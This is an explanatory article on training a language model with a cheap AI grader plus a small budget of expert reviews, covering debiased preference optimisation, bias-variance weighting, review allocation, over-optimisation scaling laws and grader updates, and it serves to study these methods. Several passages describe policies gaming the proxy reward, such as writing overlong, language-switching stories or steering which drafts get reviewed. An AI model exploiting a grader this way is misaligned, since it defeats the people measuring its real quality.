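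The weight w applies to human-labelled pairs that came from another model. It is the probability that the current generating model would write the two outputs, divided by the probability that the other model would. If the current model is three times as likely to write the first draft and half as likely to write the second, w is 1.5. A company could in principle use this weight to reuse last year's reviews. But the ratio covers whole outputs, so small per-token differences multiply. If each of 1,000 tokens in one draft is 1% more likely under the current model, that draft's ratio is about 21,000, and its review would outweigh all the others. The theory for debiased DPO assumes bounded ratios, which is a strong assumption for long reports.

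Xia and colleagues also debias identity preference optimisation (IPO), which estimates the probability that people would prefer the policy's output to the reference model's. This version keeps the weights within a fixed range, which reduces noise but can let some bias back in. The theoretical error bound includes the product of the error in the AI's preferences and the error in the weights, so the method can tolerate a moderate error in one if the other is small. The method generates new outputs throughout training, and the AI judge must score them.

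In their main experiments, they flipped 40% of the true labels at random to imitate a biased judge, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. The table compares training on the pooled labels, debiased training, and training with every label true. The two "weak judge" rows use a second language model's judgments instead of flipped labels. Scores are win rates against the starting model for film reviews and mainly against the dataset's reference responses for the other tasks, where the model's answers were generated with little randomness.

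| Task | Method | Source of "human" labels | Pooled | Debiased | All true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | DPO | gpt-4o-mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | DPO | People, existing dataset | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | DPO | People, existing dataset | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | DPO | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Positive film reviews | IPO | gpt-4o-mini | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
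| Summaries | IPO | Qwen3-1.7B | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue | IPO | Qwen3-1.7B | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| Summaries, weak judge | IPO | gpt-oss-20b | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

The film-review model has 125 million parameters, and the other tasks used Qwen2.5-1.5B. Debiasing beat pooling in every row. It recovered most of the loss from the bad labels for DPO, but the gains for IPO were smaller. An offline version of IPO without debiasing scored 73.1% on summaries, slightly above the debiased version's 71.7%.

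These results support the running example less than they seem to. Xia and colleagues collected no new human judgments. Random flips also don't favour any particular kind of output, whereas a grader biased towards long drafts is wrong in the same direction each time. The weak-judge rows are more realistic, but debiasing closed a smaller share of the gap in them. Twenty per cent of the 25,000 film reviews would also be around 5,000 trusted labels, and the company has 100.

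The comparison also lacks a policy trained only on the trusted 20%. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the AI labels helped or the correction only kept them from making the policy worse.

### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

An unbiased update has to give the expert's gradient full weight. If the expert has reviewed only a few drafts, that gradient is mostly noise, and no number of extra grades can remove all of it. Frankel and colleagues therefore let the weight on human labels fall below 1. Their method, ABC-Align, combines the same three gradients with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

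g = a g_expert + b g_grader, other + (1 − a − b) g_grader, reviewed.

Setting a to 1 gives PP-SSL, with b in place of λ. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 gives training on the grader alone.

Suppose the grader's average gradient differs from the true gradient G by a bias of size B. The expert's gradient has a total weight of a and the grader's gradients have a total weight of 1 − a, so the combined update has a bias of (1 − a)B, whatever the value of b. B is zero if the grader scores every draft two points too high, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the advantages, but it isn't zero if the grader overrates long drafts.

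The noise comes from two independent groups of drafts. Write σ² and σ_f² for the variances of the expert's and the grader's gradients on a single draft, and C for their covariance, which measures how far they vary together. Each reviewed draft contributes both gradients, so the covariance affects the first group. Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the update:

V = (1 − a)² B² + [a² σ² + (1 − a − b)² σ_f² + 2a(1 − a − b)C] / n + b² σ_f² / N.

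When N is very large, the last term is negligible. For a given a, the bracket is smallest when 1 − a − b = −aC/σ_f². Substituting this leaves a²S, where S = σ² − C²/σ_f² is the part of the expert's variation that the grader can't explain. The error becomes

V = (1 − a)² B² + a² S/n.

An unbiased method has a = 1, so its error can't fall below S/n, however many outputs the grader scores. This is the variance floor. Letting a vary and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and its error:

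a* = B² / (B² + S/n), V* = a* S/n.

With standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, S is 1 − 0.64, or 0.36. With 100 reviews, the floor is 0.0036. The earlier table shows 0.0037 because it includes the noise from a finite number of grades.

| Grader's bias B | Best weight a* | Error at a* | Error of the best unbiased method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.0026 | 0.0036 |
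| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |

When the grader is badly biased, the expert's weight is almost 1. With a bias of 0.02, the best update relies mainly on the grader, and the update's error is a tenth of the floor. At a bias of 0.06, a* is 0.5, so the expert and the grader get equal weight.

Shoham and colleagues' method for tuning λ doesn't work for a. Changing a also changes the expected gradient, so an update can become shorter because it is more biased. To correct for this, Frankel and colleagues split the human-labelled examples into two halves and use products of gradients from different halves. Suppose the average residuals in the two halves are −1.8 and −1.4. Their product, 2.52, is an unbiased estimate of the square of the true average residual, because the errors in the two halves are independent. Squaring the overall average of −1.6 would overestimate it on average, because squaring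 makes noise in either direction positive.

### Results for ABC-Align

The experiments with language models used versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Like Xia and colleagues, Frankel and colleagues took their trusted labels from existing datasets, or from maths problems whose answers a program can check. In most of the preference experiments, they simulated the proxy by flipping labels. The table shows three of the results, as accuracy on pairs the models had not seen.

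| Training | Trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 20% of proxy labels flipped | 1%, about 780 | 0.64 | at most 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Reward model, real proxy that agrees with 82% of labels | 5%, about 3,900 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| DPO, 10% of proxy labels flipped | 5%, about 3,000 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

These experiments include a model trained on the trusted labels alone, which the debiased DPO experiments lack, so they show that the proxy contributed something. The DPO data came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 originally supplied the preferences, so the trusted labels there are only loosely "human".

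Some of the reward-model figures are hard to explain. When the proxy was a random, untrained model that agreed with the labels half the time, ABC-Align still reached 0.71, against 0.66 for the trusted labels alone. Such a proxy contains no information about preferences, so the gain must have another cause, perhaps an effect of the weighting on training, or chance. The best result, 0.78, came with a proxy that agreed with 74% of the labels, even though another proxy agreed with 82%. And in a test of fixed weights, ABC-Align reached only about 0.68 with 5% trusted labels and 10% flipped, but 0.77 in the harder setting with 1% trusted and 20% flipped. Other teams should repeat these experiments before a company relies on the size of the gains.

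The maths experiment is the closest to the running example because the model learned from its own new outputs. The experiment used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that trains on the advantages of the answers to each prompt. The model solved 72.1% of new problems when 5% of the prompts had trusted scores, and 75.2% when 30% did. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower.

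In that experiment, the trusted scorer graded all eight answers to each selected prompt. Checking eight numerical answers costs almost nothing, but eight expert reviews cost $3,200, so the company's $40,000 would cover only 12 questions. The company could generate smaller groups, but with one reviewed draft per question it would have no expert advantages. GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's scores, so the company should calculate the expert's and the grader's advantages separately before combining their gradients. Mixing the scores first gives a different update, and the formulas don't apply to it.

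### When some bias is reasonable

The company should keep the unbiased estimate for measuring quality. It will use the result to decide whether to release the policy or replace the grader, and a biased estimate would partly reproduce the grader's own scores. Training can tolerate more bias in exchange for less noise, because noisy updates waste effort and can make the policy worse.

The best weight depends on the bias, which the company doesn't know. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the residuals have a variance of 0.4, so 100 reviews estimate the average residual with a standard error of 0.063. That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a bias of 0.02 from one of 0.1, even though the best weights for those biases are 0.10 and 0.74. Underestimating the bias is the worse mistake, so when the company is unsure, it should lean towards the expert. If the bias is 0.02 and the company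 uses a weight of 0.74, the error is 0.0020, still below the unbiased method's 0.0036. If the bias is 0.1 and it uses a weight of 0.10, the error is 0.0081, more than twice the unbiased method's.

Averaging over many updates also reduces noise but not bias. If every update used 100 fresh reviews and had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.06, the average error over 1,000 updates would have a standard deviation of about 0.002. When B is 0.1, a weight of 0.74 leaves a bias of 0.026, which averaging would not reduce. In their analysis of long training runs, Frankel and colleagues likewise find that smaller steps shrink the contribution of noise but not of bias. They describe a variant of the method that removes the bias gradually.

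But the company can't afford new reviews for every update. It would reuse the same 100, so many of the sampling errors would recur. The formula for a single update is therefore a better guide to its choice. A company that receives new reviews throughout training has a stronger reason to keep its estimate close to unbiased.

The formula also treats B as a property of the grader alone, but B also depends on what the policy writes. Training makes overrated drafts more common, so a bias of 0.02 at the start can grow. This fits Christiano's advice to let cheap hints guide early training and shift the weight towards the real reward later. During training, the company could begin with a low weight on the expert's scores and raise it as the residuals in new reviews grow.

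The kind of error matters as well as its average size. The company may reasonably accept a grader that slightly prefers drafts with charts in return for steadier training. It shouldn't accept one that misses a mileage mismatch in one draft out of 50. A three-point error that rare adds only 0.06 to the average residual, but a client who relies on that draft to buy 40 buses is affected by the full error.

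## Spending the review budget

The combined estimate adds the grader's average on many drafts to the average residual on the few the expert reviewed. The first average becomes more precise with more grades, and the second with more reviews. A company that pays for both has to decide how many of each to buy, and then which drafts the expert should review.

### How many grades to buy for each review

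Suppose the company grades N drafts at a cost of c each and reviews n others at a cost of C each. Write s for the standard deviation (spread) of the grades and r for the spread of the residuals. The estimate has a variance of

V = s²/N + r²/n,

and the total cost is cN + Cn, ignoring the few dollars it takes to grade the reviewed drafts as well.

One more dollar spent on grades lowers V by about s²/(cN²). One more dollar spent on reviews lowers it by about r²/(Cn²). If one of these were larger, the company could reduce the error by moving a dollar towards it, so they must be equal at the best split. Rearranging gives

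n/N = (r/s) × √(c/C).

If a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the expert's, and the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the best weighting gives the grades a standard deviation of 0.8 and the residuals one of 0.6. A grade costs $0.04 and a review $400, so n/N is (0.6/0.8) × √(0.04/400) = 0.0075, or one review for every 133 grades. Because of the square root, the 10,000-fold difference in cost makes reviews rarer by a factor of only 100. The $40,000 then buys about 99 reviews and 13,000 grades.

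| Grades | Reviews | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0042 |
| 13,000 | 99 | 0.0037 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 0.0040 |

The exact split matters little. Getting the ratio wrong by a factor of two in either direction would raise the variance by less than 1%. If the company is going to grade all 100,000 drafts for training anyway, it can spend the whole $40,000 on reviews.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a more general rule. In the terms used here, the share of drafts to review is

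p = √( (c/C) × M / (σ² − M) ),

where M is the average squared residual and σ² is the variance of the expert's scores. This matches the simpler formula when the residuals average zero and are unrelated to the grades. If M is close to σ² or larger, the rule is to drop the grader and spend everything on reviews. A grader that scores every draft 1.6 points too high would fail this test in the example, even if it ranked the drafts perfectly. The company should therefore subtract the grader's average error before applying the rule.

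Nobody knows these spreads in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues either borrowed them from a related dataset or collected expensive labels for the first 200 examples. At $400 each, 200 reviews would cost the company twice its budget, but a pilot of 20 or 30 should be enough because a split near the best one works almost as well.

### Choosing which drafts to review

The company could pick drafts for the expert at random, or it could look for drafts that will tell it more.

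| Which drafts the expert reviews | What this finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones | The grader's usual error | Most rare faults |
| Ones where the grader is unsure | Drafts whose grades vary when the grader repeats them | Errors the grader makes every time |
| Ones where two graders disagree | Faults that only one grader notices | Errors the graders share |
| Ones where a mistake would be costly | Errors that could hurt a client badly | Errors in ordinary drafts |

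If a grader always gives a 9 to a well-formatted draft that misreads its sources, its scores show no sign of uncertainty, so reviewing only the uncertain cases would miss the error. Two graders built on the same language model may well both give the draft a 9, so checking where they disagree might not catch it either.

Zrnic and Candès (2024) show in *Active Statistical Inference* that the best way to estimate an average is to review each draft with a probability proportional to the expected size of the grader's error on it (strictly, the square root of the expected squared error). Suppose a tenth of 10,000 drafts are about vehicle fleets. The grader's errors average zero everywhere, but their spread is 1.8 for fleet drafts and 0.2 for the rest, which makes 0.6 overall. Under the rule, a fleet draft is nine times as likely as another draft to go to the expert, so 100 reviews would include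 about 50 fleet drafts. The average residual would have a variance of 0.0013, compared with 0.0036 for random choice, which would need 278 reviews to do as well.

### Correcting for selective review

Selective reviews give a biased average unless the company reweights them. Suppose the grader is right on average about ordinary drafts but scores fleet drafts 2 points too high. Its average error across all 10,000 drafts is 0.2. But half of the 100 reviewed drafts are about fleets, so the average error among them is 1.0. If the grader's overall average is 7.0, the company would subtract 1.0 and report a true average of 6.0, when the correct figure is 6.8.

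Christiano's algorithm fixes this by dividing each residual by the draft's probability of review. That probability is 1 in 20 for fleet drafts and 1 in 180 for ordinary drafts, so each fleet review represents 20 drafts and each ordinary review represents 180. The 50 fleet reviews contribute 50 × 20 × (−2), or −2,000 points, and the ordinary reviews contribute zero on average. Dividing the total by 10,000 drafts gives the correct value of −0.2.

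Reweighting makes the estimate right on average, but it can make it very noisy. If the company thinks a draft is safe and gives it a 1-in-2,000 chance of review, and an expert then finds its grade is 4 points too high, that one review moves the overall average by 0.8 points. Giving a draft no chance of review is worse, because reweighting can't correct for a kind of draft that experts never see.

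Zrnic and Candès therefore mix selective review with random choice. The table shows the variance in the first fleet example, where the errors average zero, for a company that correctly guesses where the large errors are and for one that guesses the opposite.

| How the company chooses 100 drafts | Correct guess | Backwards guess |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| By expected error | 0.0013 | 0.0269 |
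| Half by each method | 0.0015 | 0.0061 |

The mixture keeps most of the gain from a correct guess and avoids most of the damage from a bad one. Every draft keeps at least half the chance of review it would have under random choice, so the variance is at most twice that of random choice.

An even mixture of random and selective review is only a default. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) estimates the best mixture from the data. The method fits a model of the cheap predictor's errors, tries a range of mixtures and keeps the one with the lowest predicted variance. Because the error model may be wrong too, another version chooses the mixture that performs best under the worst plausible mistake in that model. With enough data, and if the error model becomes accurate, the result is at least as good as either random or selective review. *Optimized Labeling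 Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into review probabilities. A company with 100 reviews has very little data for fitting such models, so an even mixture is a sensible start.

### Does selective review save money?

The clearest savings come from research in statistics. Zrnic and Candès estimated how many Americans approved of each presidential candidate's messaging after the 2020 election, using a model that predicted people's answers from details such as age and education. Asking the people whose answers were hardest to predict took about 25% fewer responses than asking people at random to reach the same precision, though both methods used the model's predictions. The saving was 20–25% in a study of proteins and over 60% in an analysis of age and income.

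When the survey model was trained on only 10 people, selective choice could do worse than random choice. Retraining the model after every 100 responses reversed this and saved 30–35% compared with random choice. The company is closer to the 10-person case because it has few reviews to show where its grader fails.

Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's (both models are from 2023). The expensive rating was ten judgments by one language model, and the cheap one was a smaller model's prediction. Combining the cheap rating with selective use of the expensive one took about 40% of the budget that the expensive rating alone required. Most of that saving came from adding the cheap rating. Selecting which comparisons got the expensive rating was only slightly better than choosing them randomly at a fixed rate, except when the researchers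 kept just the comparisons that were easiest and hardest for the small model. In another test with human labels, the advantage over random choice was again small. A version given the cheap rater's true errors often did much better, so poor estimates of uncertainty were part of the problem.

*RLTHF* (2025) applies selection to preference data for training language models. A language model labels every pair of outputs, and a reward model's scores help locate pairs that the language model probably labelled wrongly. People correct those, the process repeats, and the cleaned data is used for training. To get the most from limited human work, the method in effect routes each comparison to either an AI or a human annotator. This makes sense when the AI's mistakes stand out from its other labels. But if the AI always prefers the draft with more citations, a reward model trained on its labels will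 learn the same preference, and none of those pairs will look suspicious.

Ye and Benton wanted to improve a grader by adding an expert's feedback to its instructions. They tried three ways of choosing outputs for the expert to review from a pool of about 100, and found no benefit from any of them.

- They chose at random.
- They graded each output ten times and chose those whose grades varied most relative to their average.
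- They chose the outputs on which the grader's advantage differed most from the expert's.

None of the three methods produced a grader that agreed with the expert more than the others, either at the start of training or after the policy had changed. Agreement differed more between two sets of instructions written from the same outputs than between the three methods' averages.

The third method used the expert's actual scores, so a weak signal of uncertainty can't explain this result. That method also can't save money, because the expert has to score the whole pool first. A better explanation is how the feedback was used. In the survey, every answer directly corrected an average, and the researchers knew exactly how much weight to give it. In Ye and Benton's experiment, someone had to turn feedback on 5 to 10 outputs into instructions, and chance differences in wording mattered more than which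 outputs were chosen. Instructions also have no equivalent of dividing by a probability, so ten examples of the grader's worst mistakes may lead to a rubric that handles those cases and misjudges ordinary ones.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about selecting drafts to measure quality, or to train a grader on hundreds of reviews. The language model that stood in for the expert may also disagree with the grader in different ways than a person would. Selection is worth trying when the company knows from experience that one type of draft causes most of the errors. Otherwise, it will lose little by choosing drafts at random.

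Ye and Benton needed feedback on only 10 outputs to write a rubric, a tiny fraction of the number of expert scores they needed to compare candidate rubrics. A company that budgets only for the reviews used to write rubrics will run out of reviews before it can find out which rubric is best.

### When some drafts matter far more than others

One report may affect a $500 purchase and another a $6 million bus fleet. Christiano considers decisions whose importance ranges from one cent to $10,000. If large and small decisions are equally common, training can practically ignore the small ones. Training is harder when small decisions are much more common. For example, if decisions that matter ten times as much are a tenth as common, the decisions at each level of importance matter equally in total, so the policy has to do well at every level.

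His solution is importance sampling, which means training on important cases more often and scaling down their rewards to match. Suppose 9,900 of the company's questions have stakes of 1 and 100 have stakes of 100. If the company draws questions evenly, major ones rarely come up in training, and each causes a huge update. The company can instead draw each major question 100 times as often as each ordinary one and divide its reward by 100. About half of the training episodes then involve major questions, and all the rewards are of similar size. The balance between the two groups stays correct because the higher frequency offsets the smaller rewards.

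The same idea applies to reviews. To estimate the total harm that the grader's errors could do, the company should make each report's chance of review proportional to its stakes multiplied by the grader's expected error, and again divide each result by that chance. If the company only wants to stop bad reports from reaching clients, it doesn't need to reweight the results, because the expert corrects the drafts directly.

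Choosing drafts for review by their stakes makes it easier for the policy to predict which ones the expert will read, because the question reveals the stakes. Reweighting compensates for this on average by making the rare reviews of ordinary drafts count for more in training.

Importance sampling also requires someone to recognise the important cases beforehand, and a harmless-looking question about tyre pressure may turn out to affect safety. It does little to prevent very rare disasters. If one report in 50,000 could bankrupt a client, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if training repeats that case many times. Christiano suggests simulated cases as a partial remedy, but doubts that anyone knows how to handle such decisions well.

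### One careful review or sixteen quick ones

The company can buy sixteen 15-minute ratings for the price of one four-hour review, so 1,600 quick ratings cost the same as 100 careful reviews. If the true quality of drafts has a variance of 1, and a quick rating adds independent error with a variance of 2, the average of 1,600 quick ratings has a variance of 3/1,600, or about 0.0019. The average of 100 careful reviews has a variance of 0.01.

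The quick ratings give a much more accurate estimate if their errors cancel out. But if hurried readers are too generous by an average of b, the expected squared error is 0.0019 + b², and the advantage disappears once b exceeds 0.09. On a ten-point scale where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 2, a bias of 0.09 is less than a fifth of a point.

Buying both quick ratings and careful reviews removes the bias, but it helps only a little in this example. The best split is about 240 quick ratings and 85 careful reviews, which gives a variance of 0.0092. Quick ratings are too noisy to justify much of the budget at $25 each, but a grader that is no more accurate can be worth using at 4 cents.

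Sixteen quick opinions on the same pair of drafts have a similar limit. If each reader independently picks the better draft 70% of the time, the majority is right about 95% of the time. But if the worse draft misreports a source and none of the readers open it, all sixteen may choose that draft. Buying more quick ratings therefore helps most with faults that readers can see but judge inconsistently, such as unclear writing.

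*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) examines this trade-off for labels used to draw out what a model can already do. A model that can already recognise a misread source may need only a few reliable examples to show that the company cares about such errors, while one that can't may need far more.

The best mix depends on the model and the task, so a project can look for it as it goes. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) does this for image segmentation, where a model learns to outline objects. The method spends part of the budget on a mixture of rough and full annotations, trains several models on different proportions of them, and fits a curve to predict the improvement from adding more of each. It then uses those predictions to decide how to spend the next part of the budget. The results came close to those of the best fixed mixtures,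 which nobody could have identified beforehand. The company could do the same with a reward model, which takes much less compute to retrain than the policy, but it would have to set aside some careful reviews to compare the versions.

More recent evidence suggests that written reasons improve quality with little extra work. In their story-writing experiment, Ye and Benton trained one grader to predict only the expert's scores, using 20,000 samples at first and 10,000 more in each round. Training against this grader led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. Graders that learned from the expert's written assessments were far more robust. With 3,000 samples at first and 1,500 more in each round, they recovered around 80% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores, and leaving the scores out of the feedback made no difference. The expert in the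 running example already writes down her reasons, so using them adds almost no work.

### Paying to see the reward

All these methods use a fixed rule to choose drafts for review, but a learner could also decide for itself when a review is worth requesting. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study agents that see a reward only if they incur a query cost. The difficulty is estimating the long-run value of information about the reward.

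Suppose the expert gives the agent's usual report structure a score of 6, and would give a new structure either 4 or 7, with equal probability. The new structure's expected score is 5.5, so the agent should keep the old one unless it learns more. If a $400 review would reveal the new structure's score, the agent would have a 50% chance of switching and gaining a point on every later draft. If a point is worth $10 per draft, the expected gain is $5 per remaining draft, and the review pays for itself when more than 80 drafts remain. At the end of training, too few drafts would remain to justify the cost.

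Real reviews are noisy, and the value of one depends on which others the agent will request later, which depends on their results. Krueger and colleagues note that the exact value is intractable to compute even for multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between a few options with unknown payoffs, so they propose and test several rules of thumb. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, approach the problem by simulating possible sequences of actions, queries and results. In one of their examples, every reward affects the value of the agent's first choice, so the agent should query them all.

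These papers use problems small enough to list every situation in a table, which is impossible for research reports. They also assume an agent whose objective includes rewards it never sees, so it has no incentive to avoid a review that would go badly. An ordinary policy is trained only on the scores it receives, and it could gain a great deal by requesting reviews of its best drafts and leaving the rest to the grader. If the company automates the choice of drafts for review, a separate program that the policy can't influence should make that choice.

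## Running the training loop: optimise, audit, stop, update

The company tested its grader on drafts from the starting policy. Training makes highly graded drafts more common, so after a few hundred steps the grader is scoring drafts unlike those the expert checked. The company therefore has to pause training periodically for an audit. The expert reviews some new drafts, and the company then continues training, stops, or repairs the grader.

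### Signs of over-optimisation

A proxy reward that keeps rising while the audited score falls is the decisive sign of overoptimisation. Audits are expensive, so it helps to know what else changes when this happens.

The within-prompt correlation between grader and expert tends to shrink during training. At the start, some bus drafts cite sources and others don't, and both the grader and the expert score the ones that do higher. Once every draft cites sources, the drafts differ mostly in ways the grader and the expert score differently, such as how confident they sound. Ye and Benton found that the correlation fell faster for graders that were easier to exploit. They also found that the first-order estimate of the expert's gain overwhelmingly predicted gains, even while the expert's score was falling, so it can't replace audits.

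Outputs may also become long or uniform. In one of Ye and Benton's runs, the expert's score dropped sharply when the stories became extremely long and began switching between languages. Uniform outputs are weaker evidence against a grader, because outputs also became repetitive when Ye and Benton trained the policy for too long on the expert's own scores.

### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation without paying for a huge number of human judgments. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human evaluators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. The gold model could then score a policy at every stage of its training against a proxy.

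They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output the trained policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is now than at the start. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. Writing d for its square root, and counting the gold score R from the starting policy's level, they found

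R = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

R = d (α − βd) for best-of-N selection.

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to results for up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at log d = α/β − 1. The policy has 85% of the maximum gain at half that distance and 61% at twice that distance, whatever the constants are. For best-of-N selection, the figures are 75% and zero. Stopping too early therefore loses less gain than stopping too late by the same factor. In these experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the same percentages apply approximately at half and twice the number of steps.

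Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall after the peak. Suppose a grade equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Drafts graded one point higher are then half a point better on average. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind slow the improvement but never reverse it. A fall must have another cause, such as a type of output that the proxy consistently overrates.

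They also tested the usual safeguard, a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. It affected the gold score the same way as stopping early, although they warned that this might depend on the training settings. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Adding a correction for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

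The other extension concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. The logarithm comes from a simple selection problem. In their model, the quality of each output is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so a comparison provides no information about any other output. M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9.

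Under this rule, a hundred times as much data justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence, since the natural log of 100 is about 4.6. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

All these studies used a language model as the standard of quality. An LLM judge with a rubric also starts with knowledge that didn't come from the company's comparisons. The company can assume its curve has the same general shape, but it has to audit to find where the curve peaks.

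### Human feedback during training

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that a reward model could replace human judgment on more than 99% of an agent's behaviour. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and trained on the reward model's predictions. A person watched pairs of clips from its recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model trained on all the choices so far, using the formula

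probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons gave results close to training on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the method matched or beat ordinary training on some of them but could not get past the first level of Qbert. People needed 3 to 5 seconds for a typical comparison, and between 30 minutes and 5 hours for a whole task.

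The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, which made rallies extremely long. The reward model had not learned enough from the early clips to judge the later behaviour. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

The running example has the same need but far fewer judgments. At $400 each, 5,500 expert reviews would cost $2.2 million.

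### Updating the grader's prompt

Ye and Benton tested how far a project can reduce the number of expert judgments when each output is a long piece of writing. They used a stronger model as the expert in two settings. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment research project and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The proxy was the same model as the policy, prompted to grade. The expert wrote an assessment and gave a score from 0 to 100.

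Their first protocol changes only the grader's instructions. For the stories, it works as follows.

1. The policy writes new stories, and the expert assesses a sample of them.
2. A strong model compares the expert's assessments of 10 stories with the grader's, and writes a rubric that should bring the grader closer to the expert. It does this 20 times.
3. The three rubrics with the highest within-prompt correlation on 800 other stories, all scored by the expert, together form the new proxy.
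4. The policy trains for 50 steps. The reward for each story is an average over six grades.
5. The expert scores 100 new stories. If the average has not fallen by a standard deviation or more since the last check, training continues for another 50 steps. Otherwise, the process returns to step 1.

The expert's scores from each check go into a store that the researchers reuse when they next compare rubrics.

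Ye and Benton measured each method by the share of a performance gap it recovered. The full gap is the improvement from training directly on around 100,000 or more scores from the expert. It was 39 points for the stories and 18 for the research plans.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the policy's own instructions, without training | 0% | 25% |
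| Training on the grader, without updating it | 8% | 39% |
| Updating the grader's rubric | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the grader | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The second row flatters the simple method slightly, because the researchers used the expert to find the last checkpoint before the score fell.

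Rubric updates helped with the stories, where 35% of the gap is about 14 points. For Haiku 4.5, they did no better than the grader's original prompt. In both settings, nearly all the improvement came in the first round. After that, the policy had learned to satisfy the grader, and changing the grader's instructions rarely restored its original agreement with the expert. A project that relies on rubrics should therefore expect only one useful update, perhaps two.

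Complete examples of the expert's grading worked less well than rubrics when the grader used the same examples for every task. Examples specific to each story topic recovered around 35% of the gap, using about 5,000 expert samples, but they brought no improvement for Haiku 4.5.

### Fine-tuning the grader on new feedback

The second protocol changes the grader's weights. The expert first assesses a large batch of outputs from the starting policy, and the grader is trained to reproduce both the reasons and the scores. The policy then trains against this grader for a fixed number of steps. The expert assesses a batch of the policy's latest outputs, the grader is trained on these new assessments, and the policy resumes training from where it stopped.

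| Setting | First batch | Each later batch | Steps between batches | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Research plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Research plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

The first batch has to be large. In the story setting, fine-tuning on a small number of samples made the grader agree less with the expert, and agreement recovered only with more data and repeated passes through it. A company that fine-tuned its grader on 100 reviews might well make it worse.

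Ye and Benton also trained a new policy from scratch against each of the updated graders. The grader that had seen only the starting policy's stories did not recover the full gap, but the graders from the second and third rounds did. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, but the later two did better after several hundred steps, when the policy had begun to write the kinds of story on which the first grader failed. The company could use this result to save money, because repeating the training run requires computing and another $4,000 of automated grades, but no extra expert time.

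### Why reasons helped more than scores

As the previous section described, graders trained only on the expert's scores soon led to over-optimisation, even with the largest number of samples. Each update restored their agreement with the expert on the current stories, but it disappeared within a few hundred steps.

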